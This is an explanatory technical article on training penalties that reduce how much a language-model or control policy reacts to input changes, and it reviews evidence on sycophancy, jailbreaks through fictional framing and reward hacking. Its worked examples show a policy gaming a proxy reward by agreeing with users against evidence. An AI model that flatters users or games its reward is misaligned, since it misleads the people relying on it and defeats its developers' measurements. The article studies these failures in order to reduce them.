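# Training penalties that limit how sensitive an AI policy is to its inputs: methods, costs and measured effects on alignment

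## What does it mean to limit a policy's sensitivity, and why do it?

A sensitivity penalty is a term that a developer adds to a model's training objective to make its output change less when its input changes. Researchers first wanted it for image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews a large literature on it. It now also has a use in language models. A chat model may answer a factual question correctly, then get it wrong when the user mentions a mistaken opinion. It may refuse a plain request for help building a bomb, then comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both failures as responses to irrelevant cues, here the opinion and the fictional frame. A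 developer may want to train the model to respond less to such cues.

A related group of methods penalises the size of the gradient used to update the policy in training. The formulas look similar, but this gradient is different from the policy's sensitivity to its inputs. Most of the direct evidence on reward hacking concerns the training gradient.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Repeating that step gives a probability for every possible response. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for each input, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under policy π. A policy's *input sensitivity* is how much its output distribution changes when its input changes.

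The model first learns to predict ordinary text over a long training phase. Fine-tuning then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good responses, and each update makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead generates its own output, called a *rollout*, and a scoring procedure gives it a number, the reward. The update makes the rollout more probable if its reward is above a baseline, often the average reward of several rollouts on the same prompt, and less probable if it is below.

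Developers can rarely write down what they want as a formula, so the score is a stand-in. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls the wanted quantity the true reward and the stand-in the *proxy reward*, and considers three kinds of proxy. The first is a reward model, a network fitted to human annotators' choices between pairs of responses. Developers usually make the Bradley–Terry assumption that annotators prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The second is a rule-based reward, a fixed check that often adds one term for a correct final answer to another for the required format, such as a box around the answer. The third is the verdict of a judging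 model, another language model that the developer prompts with the question, the scoring criteria and sometimes the correct answer.

*Reward hacking*, or proxy exploitation, means raising the proxy reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their simulations, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for commuting time when cars drive as people normally do, but the correlation breaks down once an algorithm optimises speed. The definition excludes mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's, and bad results from a score that never correlated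 with the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the common explanation that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores carry little information.

### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard is to keep the policy near its starting point. Let π₀ be a fixed reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The *KL penalty* is a charge for moving the output distribution away from π₀. The developer maximises the average, over training prompts x, of

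E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)),

where E[r(x, y)] is the expected proxy reward of a response y from π, and β sets the price of moving away. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and it becomes large when P puts weight on outputs that are very improbable under Q. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the penalty by averaging log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the rollouts it already has. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the form of regularisation in most such training as of 2026. Some developers have dropped it where the reward is rule-based because, as Ackermann and colleagues note, it slows training and may not improve the result.

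If we ignore the limits of the network, the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Deserved and undeserved reward enter this formula in the same way, which is one reason a KL penalty may fail to stop reward hacking.

### Why limit the response to a cue?

Some errors in proxy rewards have a recognisable trigger in the prompt, and the best-documented trigger is the user's opinion. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could judge correctly when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing with it in about 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers then tried removing the internal direction that carried agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement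 with right ones or causing some other problem.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how such errors affect the policy. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts. For each prompt that contained a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then increased the optimisation pressure by sampling more and more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

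Their theory also suggests where a limit on the policy might help. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the rise in agreement on a prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base policy's probability of agreeing, multiplied by the gap in exponentiated reward between agreeing and correcting. The rise can be reduced by closing the gap, which means fixing the proxy, or by making p(1 − p) small, which happens when the policy is already confident of the right answer whatever the user thinks. Insensitivity to the user is not enough to make p(1 − p) small, because a policy that ignored the user but had no idea of the answer would have p near one half, where the product is largest. A limit would therefore have to hold during reinforcement learning, not only before it.

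The argument covers only some reward hacks, because many of the cues that proxies over-reward are in the response, not the prompt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies cues such as a response's length and number of paragraphs, and Ackermann and colleagues describe a judging model that gives high reward to wrong answers with a particular format. A policy that wrote long, heavily formatted answers to every prompt would exploit these errors without being sensitive to its input. A limit on input sensitivity is therefore most relevant to hacks triggered by something in the prompt.

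### Three quantities in one small policy

Discussions of sensitivity easily run together the derivative of the output with respect to the input, the change in the output when the prompt changes by a definite amount, and the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights. A policy small enough to compute by hand keeps them apart. Suppose it chooses between answers A and B, with

P(A) = σ(2·x₁ + 3·x₂).

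Here x₁ is the strength of the evidence for A, and x₂ is the user's stated opinion (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for none). Their weights are 2 and 3, so an opinion counts for more than one unit of evidence. If the evidence is 1 and the user states no opinion, the input is (1, 0) and P(A) = σ(2) = 0.881.

The derivative of P(A) with respect to the input is P(A)·P(B) times the weights, which at (1, 0) is 0.105 × (2, 3) = (0.210, 0.315). This vector's length, or norm, is 0.379. For a function with several outputs, the *Jacobian* is the matrix of all such derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. This policy's outputs, P(A) and P(B), sum to 1, so its Jacobian has the rows (0.210, 0.315) and (−0.210, −0.315). Two measures of the Jacobian's size are common in the literature. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here 0.535. The spectral norm is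 the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is also 0.535 here, because the two rows point along the same line, but in general it is smaller. For example, a matrix with 0.3 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 0.5 and spectral norm 0.4. A language model's prompt consists of discrete tokens, so the derivative is taken with respect to their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts them.

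The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, so it describes the whole function, whereas a Jacobian describes one point. For a smooth function with one output, it equals the largest gradient norm at any point. Luo and colleagues show that the exact constant of the sigmoid is 1/4, where earlier work had listed 1, so the constant of P(A) is √13/4, or about 0.90. The policy's local sensitivity reaches that value wherever 2·x₁ + 3·x₂ = 0, where it is undecided. At (1, 0) the policy is fairly confident, and its local sensitivity is less than half the maximum. For functions with several outputs, the spectral norm of the Jacobian replaces the gradient norm. Its value at any single point is only a lower bound on the constant, as *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*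 (2025) states.

If the user says B, the input becomes (1, −1) and P(A) falls to σ(−1) = 0.269. Extrapolating from the derivative gives 0.881 − 0.315 = 0.566, which would leave A as the more likely answer. The extrapolation fails to predict the change to B because the sigmoid gets steeper as P(A) falls towards 0.5. Irpan and colleagues call the plain request, here (1, 0), the *clean prompt*, and the same request with an added cue that should not matter, here (1, −1), the *wrapped prompt*. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures this kind of sensitivity as the probability of the nudged answer on the biased prompt minus its probability on the clean one, which here is 0.731 − 0.119 = 0.612. Another measure is the KL divergence from the first answer distribution to the second, which is 0.83. The KL penalty instead compares two policies on the same prompt, so it would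 be zero if training never moved the policy from its reference, while the divergence between the two prompts would still be 0.83.

The *parameter gradient* is the derivative of the training objective with respect to the weights. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for agreeing with the user and 0 otherwise. At (1, −1) the objective is then P(B), and its parameter gradient is (−0.197, 0.197), with norm 0.278. One step of size 1 along this gradient lowers the weight on evidence to 1.80 and raises the weight on opinion to 3.20. P(B) rises from 0.731 to 0.801, and the input gradient at (1, 0) rises from 0.379 to 0.446. The step increases the proxy reward while making the evidence count for less, which is a small example of reward hacking. The KL divergence from the old policy on this prompt is only 0.013.

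The input gradient and the parameter gradient share the factor P(A)·P(B), so they often shrink together. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points to a more general reason for a link, which is that in a layered network, the effect of changing an early layer's weights depends on how sensitive the later layers are to their inputs. But a small parameter gradient is no evidence that a policy ignores irrelevant cues. If the weight on opinion rises from 3 to 10, the policy at (1, −1) agrees with the user almost always, and the parameter gradient is about 0.0005 because training has almost nothing left to gain. Yet the KL divergence between the policy's answers to the clean and wrapped prompts rises from 0.83 to 6.7.

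The toy policy also shows why sensitivity is hard to limit well. Halving both of the original weights halves the Lipschitz constant and cuts the KL divergence between the two prompts to 0.26, but it also lowers P(A) on the clean prompt from 0.881 to 0.731, and the user's opinion still flips the answer. Setting only the weight on opinion to zero gives 0.881 on both prompts, but the developer must know which cue is irrelevant. Targeting a single cue may also lead the policy to rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the proxy reward while training a small Llama model. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. This result carries over only by analogy, because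 the penalty changed the reward and did not limit input sensitivity.

### The families of methods

The methods bring a few terms of their own.

- *Consistency training* means training a model to behave on an altered prompt as it does on the plain one. Irpan and colleagues do this either for the model's responses or for its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to a response.
- An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to the input or internal state that someone has chosen to alter the output as much as possible.
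- *Gradient regularisation* (GR) adds the squared size of the parameter gradient to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that training prefers flat optima. An optimum is *flat* if small changes to the weights barely change the objective, and *sharp* if they change it a lot. Proxy rewards may be more accurate at flat optima.
- *Double backpropagation* is differentiating through a gradient computation. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, and a derivative that appears in the loss requires a second pass of it, unless the developer uses an approximation.

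| Family | What the developer adds to training | Quantity constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Input-derivative penalties | A charge on the norm of the Jacobian | Derivative of the output with respect to the input, at the training points |
| Lipschitz bounds | A cap on each layer's sensitivity, for example on the spectral norm of its weight matrix | The same derivative, at every possible input |
| Adversarial training | Examples with the worst small perturbation that a search can find | Output change under a small finite change to the input or internal state |
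| Consistency training | A loss for differing from the clean prompt's response or activations | Change in output or activations under a chosen finite change of prompt |
| Gradient regularisation | A charge on the squared parameter gradient | Gradient of the objective with respect to the weights |
| KL penalty, for comparison | A charge for moving away from a reference policy | Distance between two policies on the same prompt |

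## How can the derivative with respect to the input be penalised or bounded?

The most direct way to make a network less sensitive to its input is to measure the derivative at each training example and charge for it. Let f be the network, L its ordinary training loss and J the Jacobian of its outputs at input x. The developer minimises

L(x) + λ · ‖J(x)‖²_F,

where ‖J‖²_F is the squared Frobenius norm and λ sets the price of sensitivity.

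If the input x changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by about Jδ, an approximation that is accurate only close to x. When δ is random noise with variance s² per coordinate, the average squared length of Jδ is s² · ‖J‖²_F, so the penalty discourages large average responses to slight noise. When an opponent chooses δ, the output moves by at most about ‖J‖_F times the length of δ. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses the same first-order approximation to show that the penalised loss is roughly an upper bound on the loss under the worst small change.

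The effect of a penalty also depends on which output the developer differentiates. The small policy in the previous section weighs evidence by 2 and the user's opinion by 3. At the wrapped prompt (1, −1), the Jacobian of its answer probabilities has Frobenius norm 1.00. If the weight on opinion rises to 10, the norm falls to 0.005, because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves. A penalty on that norm at that prompt would therefore favour the more sycophantic policy. The logit, the score that the sigmoid or softmax turns into a probability, has no such flat region. Its squared derivative norm is the sum of the two squared weights, which rises from 13 to 104 with the same change.

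Drucker and Le Cun (1992) penalised the derivative of the loss with respect to the input and named the procedure double backpropagation. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* that the original algorithm works only for a single output, such as a loss, and not for a classifier's list of scores. Interest grew again once researchers saw how easily tiny changes to an image fool classifiers. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) proposed Jacobian regularisation as a defence against such attacks, and Varga and colleagues (2018), followed by Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), replaced the full Jacobian with a random estimate that takes less computation.

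### The random-projection estimator

A backward pass through a network computes one row of the Jacobian, or one weighted sum of its rows. A language model has an output for each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, so computing every row for every example is impractical. Hutchinson's estimator, a general method for estimating the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), avoids computing every row.

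Pick a random vector v with one entry per output, each entry independent with mean 0 and variance 1. One backward pass from the single number v · f(x) gives vᵀJ, the sum of the rows weighted by the entries of v. Its squared length is

|vᵀJ|² = vᵀ(JJᵀ)v = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ (JJᵀ)ᵢⱼ.

The average of vᵢvⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of JJᵀ contribute to the average of |vᵀJ|². The i-th diagonal entry is the squared length of row i of J, and these squared lengths add up to ‖J‖²_F, so the average equals the penalty.

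The matrix J = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] has squared Frobenius norm 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, v = (1, 1) gives vᵀJ = (4, 6), with squared length 52, and v = (1, −1) gives (−2, −2), with squared length 8. The other two sign patterns give the same squared lengths, so the mean is also 30.

However, no single draw was close to 30. For this matrix, the variance formula from Cui and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 22 with random signs and about 42 with normally distributed entries, and the latter is more than the quantity itself. Averaging over several draws reduces the noise, but each draw requires another backward pass. Training also reduces the noise by averaging over many examples.

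### Frobenius or spectral norm?

The Frobenius norm combines the responses in all directions, while the spectral norm is the largest response in any one direction. For a matrix of rank r, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and √r times the spectral norm. The two are almost the same for the matrix above (5.48 against 5.46), but the Jacobian of a network that copies 100 input numbers to its output has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. Resistance to a chosen attack depends on the worst direction, which favours the spectral norm, but finding that direction takes extra computation. Power iteration starts from a random vector and multiplies it by J and Jᵀ in turn until it points along the direction that J stretches most. The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products to find this direction and usually needs fewer of them.

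Cui and colleagues compared these options by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. Ordinary training gave 93.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% on images altered by a 20-step search for a damaging change. The random estimate of the Frobenius norm gave 60.1% and 30.1%, and the Lanczos version of the spectral norm gave 75.6% and 45.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy with the random estimate fell to 1%, the same as guessing.

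Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the estimator, which is plausible. But they report that the Frobenius penalty was much larger than the others, so the runs differed in penalty strength as well as norm. When they cut its strength by a factor of ten, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 92.5% and robustness fell to 14.2%. Without runs at more strengths, one can't say how much of the difference is due to the norm. The effect on ordinary accuracy is clearer, since every method that gave substantial robustness reduced it a lot.

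### What is the input when the input is text?

Unlike pixel values, words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text the derivative has to be taken with respect to the embeddings. Nearly every point close to an embedding corresponds to no token, so this Jacobian describes the response to inputs that no user can type. Whether smoothness in embedding space carries over to changes of wording is an empirical question.

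Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the substitute with a method they call JacHess. Its outputs are the internal representations at every layer, where earlier methods used only the final scores. For a network with K layers, the penalty is

Σₖ ( λ₁ₖ · ‖Jₖ‖_F + λ₂ₖ · Σ_d ‖H_{k,d}‖_F ), with k running from 1 to K.

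Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k's representation with respect to the embeddings, and H_{k,d} is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, for one number d in that representation. A layer has too many numbers to compute a Hessian for each, so JacHess samples a few at random (ten worked about best) and estimates every norm with random projections. Unlike the classic penalty, JacHess does not square the norms.

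Its stronger variant alternates between minimising the ordinary loss on labelled examples and minimising only the penalty on 1,000 unlabelled ones. Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned BERT (an older text encoder), three OPT models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of short English tasks such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

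Llama 2's average GLUE score rose from 0.868 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.895. Across the five models, the gain ranged from 0.020 to 0.045 over five random seeds. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also improved, and Llama 2's expected calibration error halved from 0.034 to 0.017. When the researchers trained on one paraphrase dataset and tested on another, Llama 2's score rose from 0.790 to 0.861 in one direction and from 0.741 to 0.787 in the other.

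The classic Jacobian penalty accounts for very little of this gain. Using it on the final scores left Llama 2 slightly worse than no penalty. The model scored 0.852 when the penalty was applied to the training data and 0.863 when it was applied to unlabelled data. JacHess without its Hessian part reached 0.873, 0.005 above the baseline, so most of the gain on that model came from penalising second derivatives. On OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, JacHess without its Hessian part scored slightly below the baseline.

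To test whether smoothness in the embeddings matters for real tokens, Jukić and Šnajder replaced some of the tokens in the test inputs with a marker for an unknown word. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, Llama 2 scored 0.786 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.829 after JacHess. JacHess already led by 0.027 on intact text, and the lead grew to 0.043, so the added robustness is real but fairly small. Replacing tokens at random is also a much milder test than adding a cue chosen to mislead the model. The researchers put a small classifier on top of each network instead of using a chat model, and they measured generalisation and calibration, not sycophancy, jailbreaks or reward hacking.

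### The trouble with penalising everything

A model must be sensitive to some changes in its input. An assistant should answer differently when the user writes "without" in place of "with", but a penalty on the whole Jacobian penalises this sensitivity as much as the sensitivity that produces flattery. In the small policy, a step that reduces the penalty on the logit shrinks both weights by the same percentage, as halving them did, so opinion still has more weight than evidence.

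The penalty reduces the policy's sensitivity to its inputs, while the training loss preserves the sensitivities that help it fit the data. If every training prompt contains evidence and none contains a user's opinion, the penalty removes the weight on opinion but leaves much of the weight on evidence. A developer trying to reduce sycophancy would want this, but the penalty would also weaken the policy's response to any relevant detail missing from the training data, such as the mention of an allergy in a medical question. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning with a flawed proxy reward. If that reward favours agreement, it preserves the weight on opinion, and the penalty reduces the weight on evidence too. A derivative penalty therefore seems a poor fit for reward hacking unless the developer has another way to identify which sensitivities to spare.

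*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) describes this drawback formally. A stronger Jacobian penalty shrinks the set of feature extractors (the part of a network that turns the input into an internal representation) from which training can choose. Narrowing the choice is how regularisation prevents overfitting, but the image results above suggest that a strong penalty narrows it too far. In Jukić and Šnajder's experiments with JacHess, the penalty worked best when it was strongest on the layers that were already smoothest before fine-tuning. When they instead penalised the most sensitive layers most, Llama 2's score dropped to 0.819, compared with 0.868 for ordinary fine-tuning, presumably because the model needed those layers to be sensitive.

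### Penalising only the adversarial directions

In *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) propose penalising sensitivity only along the directions that an attack would use, instead of in every direction. They consider a group of AI agents that share an environment, where each agent observes a state s, such as the resources available, and chooses an action. The perturbation δ is a shock to that state, such as a sudden spike in demand from other agents, which they explicitly distinguish from an adversarial prompt.

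Training first runs a short search for a damaging δ. At each of its K steps, the search moves along the gradient of the system's loss with respect to the state. Write δₜ for the perturbation at step t and uₜ for the direction of the gradient there, scaled to length at most 1. The penalty is

(1/K) · Σₜ |J(s + δₜ) uₜ|²,

the average squared amount by which the action moves along those directions. Training treats uₜ as a constant and does not differentiate through it.

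The main theorem compares the policies whose Jacobian J has a spectral norm of at most γ at every state with those for which |J uₜ| is at most γ along the search path. Every policy in the first set is also in the second, because a matrix that stretches no vector by more than a factor of γ cannot stretch uₜ by more than that. The best policy in the second set therefore does at least as well on ordinary states. Mumcu and Yilmaz show that the second set can be strictly larger, assuming that the search directions stay within a fixed subspace that leaves out some directions. For example, when γ is 1, a global cap excludes a policy whose Jacobian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, but the directional cap admits it if the search only moves the second coordinate.

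That condition is stricter than it looks, because the search directions depend on the policy. The search follows the gradient of the loss, so it leaves the first coordinate unchanged only if moving it has no first-order effect on the loss. The extra sensitivity that the theorem allows therefore hardly affects the loss at the points searched. That sensitivity may still be useful over larger changes or in other situations, but the theorem does not establish this. Its result on performance is only that the directional constraint reduces performance no more than the global one does.

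In the small policy, the directional penalty equals the plain one, so the method gains nothing. The direction that most increases the loss is proportional to (2, 3), a mixture of evidence and opinion, and all of the policy's sensitivity lies along it. An adversarial direction is one that increases the loss, and it can still be relevant to the question. The developer could confine the search to the user's opinion, but would then need to know the irrelevant cue in advance.

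A second set of results shows that, with a small enough step size, the search climbs steadily without oscillating. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth in the agent's action, that the policy is differentiable in the state, and that a term involving the policy's second derivatives stays bounded along the search path. It also assumes that the search takes finitely many steps within a closed, bounded and convex set, and that the directional cap holds everywhere between one step and the next. The penalty, however, applies only at the steps themselves, and it discourages violations of the cap without preventing them.

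The preprint proposes the method and gives a theorem but reports no experiments. Mumcu and Yilmaz list several obstacles. Differentiating through the search requires storing all of it, which uses a great deal of memory, and the embedding spaces of language models make results brittle. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models with less compute by training only a small low-rank correction to each weight matrix, may also not leave enough freedom to suppress the directions concerned.

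### Bounds built into the network

All the penalties so far act only at the inputs that training happens to visit. Limiting the weights instead can bound sensitivity at every possible input. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that multiplying by the matrix cannot enlarge any change in the layer's input. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the standard result that, for a plain feedforward network whose activation functions never amplify differences, the spectral norm of the input Jacobian is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

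The product of the layers' spectral norms is often a large overestimate. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product gives a bound of 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true value is 1. The direction one layer stretches most rarely lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, and every further layer increases the overestimate.

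Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, have a further difficulty in their attention layers. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, using weights computed from dot products between the vectors. In a simplified case with no learned weights, there are two tokens that are single numbers, x and t. The first token's output is a weighted average of x and t, in which t has weight σ(xt − x²) and x has the rest. At x = 0 the two weights are equal, and a small increase in x moves the output towards t. This effect grows with t because a larger t makes the weight change faster and is also multiplied by that weight. The derivative of the output with respect to x at this point is 1/2 + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10, about 2,500 for t = 100, and grows without limit as t increases. Dot-product attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant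 over all inputs, a result that Newhouse and colleagues credit to Kim and colleagues (2021).

There is a bound if the vectors cannot grow without limit, so Newhouse and colleagues designed their transformers to limit them. They capped the size of the embeddings and the spectral norm of the weight matrices after every training step, and divided the dot products by the vector dimension d instead of the usual √d. They also changed the residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input and so can double the sensitivity at every layer. Each of their N layers outputs (N − 1)/N of its input plus 1/N of the new computation. They capped the spectral norm in two main ways. Normalisation scales down the whole matrix, whereas their "soft cap" mainly shrinks the directions that stretch too much. With a limit of 1, stretches of 2 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.25 under normalisation, and about 1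 and 0.5 under a soft cap.

A low bound reduced accuracy only slightly in small networks. On CIFAR-10 pictures, a simple network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,618.8, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the researchers altered the pictures. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. A low bound caused problems in a model of 145 million parameters trained on ordinary web text, where accuracy means the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

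| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Limit on the weights | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | normalisation to 1 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | hard cap at 8 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | soft cap at 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10¹³⁴ | normalisation to 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | normalisation to 16 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (standard model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

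Matching the standard model's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of about 10²⁶⁴ on how much the network could amplify input changes. The network was operating nowhere near this worst case, since its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, against 148,480 in the standard model. The weight limits did have a practical benefit that does not depend on the value of the bound. The model trained stably without the normalisation layers that transformers usually need, while the same design with no weight limits diverged.

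The bound's value matters when a developer wants a guarantee that small input changes won't alter the model's answer. The answer stays the same if no input change of size ε can change the difference between any two output scores by more than the gap between the best answer and the runner-up. Yan and colleagues state this condition for classifiers: up to a constant, the gap must exceed the Lipschitz bound times ε. A bound of 10 covers changes of a useful size, but a bound of 10²⁶⁴ covers only changes too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Adding a user's opinion to a prompt is a far larger change, since it inserts a whole sentence.

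## How are policies trained against the worst small change to their input?

Adversarial training works with a definite distance instead of a derivative. For each training input, the training code searches within that distance for the change that alters the policy's output most, and then adjusts the weights so that the output changes less. The developer minimises

L(θ) + λ · E_x [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π(·|x), π(·|x + δ)) ],

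where L is the ordinary training loss for weights θ, δ is the change to the input, and ε is the radius within which δ must stay. D measures how far apart two output distributions are, often as a KL divergence. This penalty constrains input sensitivity.

### Searching for the worst change

No practical method finds the exact maximum for a deep network, so training relies on a short search. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, describe a typical one:

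1. Pick a random δ.
2. Keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to δ, and move δ a step along it.
3. If δ is now outside the radius, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Shen and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.2ε.
5. Keep δ fixed and update the weights, raising the expected reward and lowering λ times the divergence between the outputs at x and x + δ.

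The loss contains two outputs and no derivative, so this method avoids double backpropagation, but each search step requires another pass through the network. Mumcu and Yilmaz's directional penalty uses a similar search but penalizes the derivative along the search path.

The search needs a random start because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero and the search would never move. The start can also determine where the search ends. Take the small policy from the earlier sections, with P(A) = σ(2·x₁ + 3·x₂), at the input (1, 0), and let ε be 0.5. Within that radius the search can lower P(A) from 0.881 to 0.549, which gives a KL divergence of 0.26, or raise it to 0.978, which gives 0.11. Both points are local maxima, so a search that starts on the side that raises P(A) stops at 0.11, and training then penalises less than half of the worst-case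 divergence.

### Control policies and the bound on lost return

The objective applies most literally to control problems, where the input is a list of measurements such as joint angles and speeds, and a small change is an ordinary sensor error. The policy typically picks an average action μ(s) for the state s and adds random noise with variance σ². The KL divergence between its outputs at s and s + δ is then |μ(s) − μ(s + δ)|² / 2σ². For a small radius ε, the penalty is therefore close to ε²/2σ² times the squared spectral norm of the Jacobian of μ.

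Shen and colleagues were more interested in faster learning than in protection from attack. Physical systems mostly change smoothly, so similar states should call for similar actions, and ruling out policies that change abruptly leaves fewer to search through. They tested the penalty on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs per setting. With TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the penalty raised the average return (the total reward over an episode) on all four robots, and returns varied less between runs. Return also fell more slowly as they added errors to the observations, whether random or chosen to mislead. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because they tuned its strength and radius but left all other settings at their defaults.

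Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out how such a penalty relates to return. In their state-adversarial formulation, an adversary changes what the policy observes, but the environment continues from the true state. If a car receives a wrong GPS reading, for example, its real position has not changed, but it may steer into a wall. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s with no adversary, Ṽ(s) the expected return under the strongest adversary, and B(s) the set of observations that the adversary may substitute for s. Their bound is

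max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The constant α does not depend on the policy. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects an error in the original constant, giving α = 2·R/(1 − γ)². R is the largest reward possible in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

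To see where this form comes from, suppose the adversary can shift the action distribution by at most τ at each step. After t + 1 actions, it has changed the course of events with probability at most (t + 1)τ, so the expected reward at step t falls by at most 2·R·(t + 1)τ. Summing γᵗ(t + 1) over all steps gives 1/(1 − γ)².

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is 20,000·R (19,802·R with the original constant, so the error hardly matters here). The discounted returns of any two policies differ by at most 200·R, so the bound is informative only when the total variation distance is below 0.01. It gives a reason to reduce the distance, but no useful guarantee for a policy that still reacts moderately to its input.

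The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues summed the penalty over the states the policy visited, and replaced total variation with a KL divergence, which bounds it and is easier to compute. They tested PPO, another standard algorithm, against five kinds of attack. On the simulated humanoid, the strongest attack reduced return from 5,271 to 884 without the penalty and from 6,624 to 6,074 with it. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it reduced return from 4,620 to 914 without the penalty and from 4,912 to 2,468 with it. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range reduced an ordinary policy's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, while a policy trained with the penalty still scored 21.

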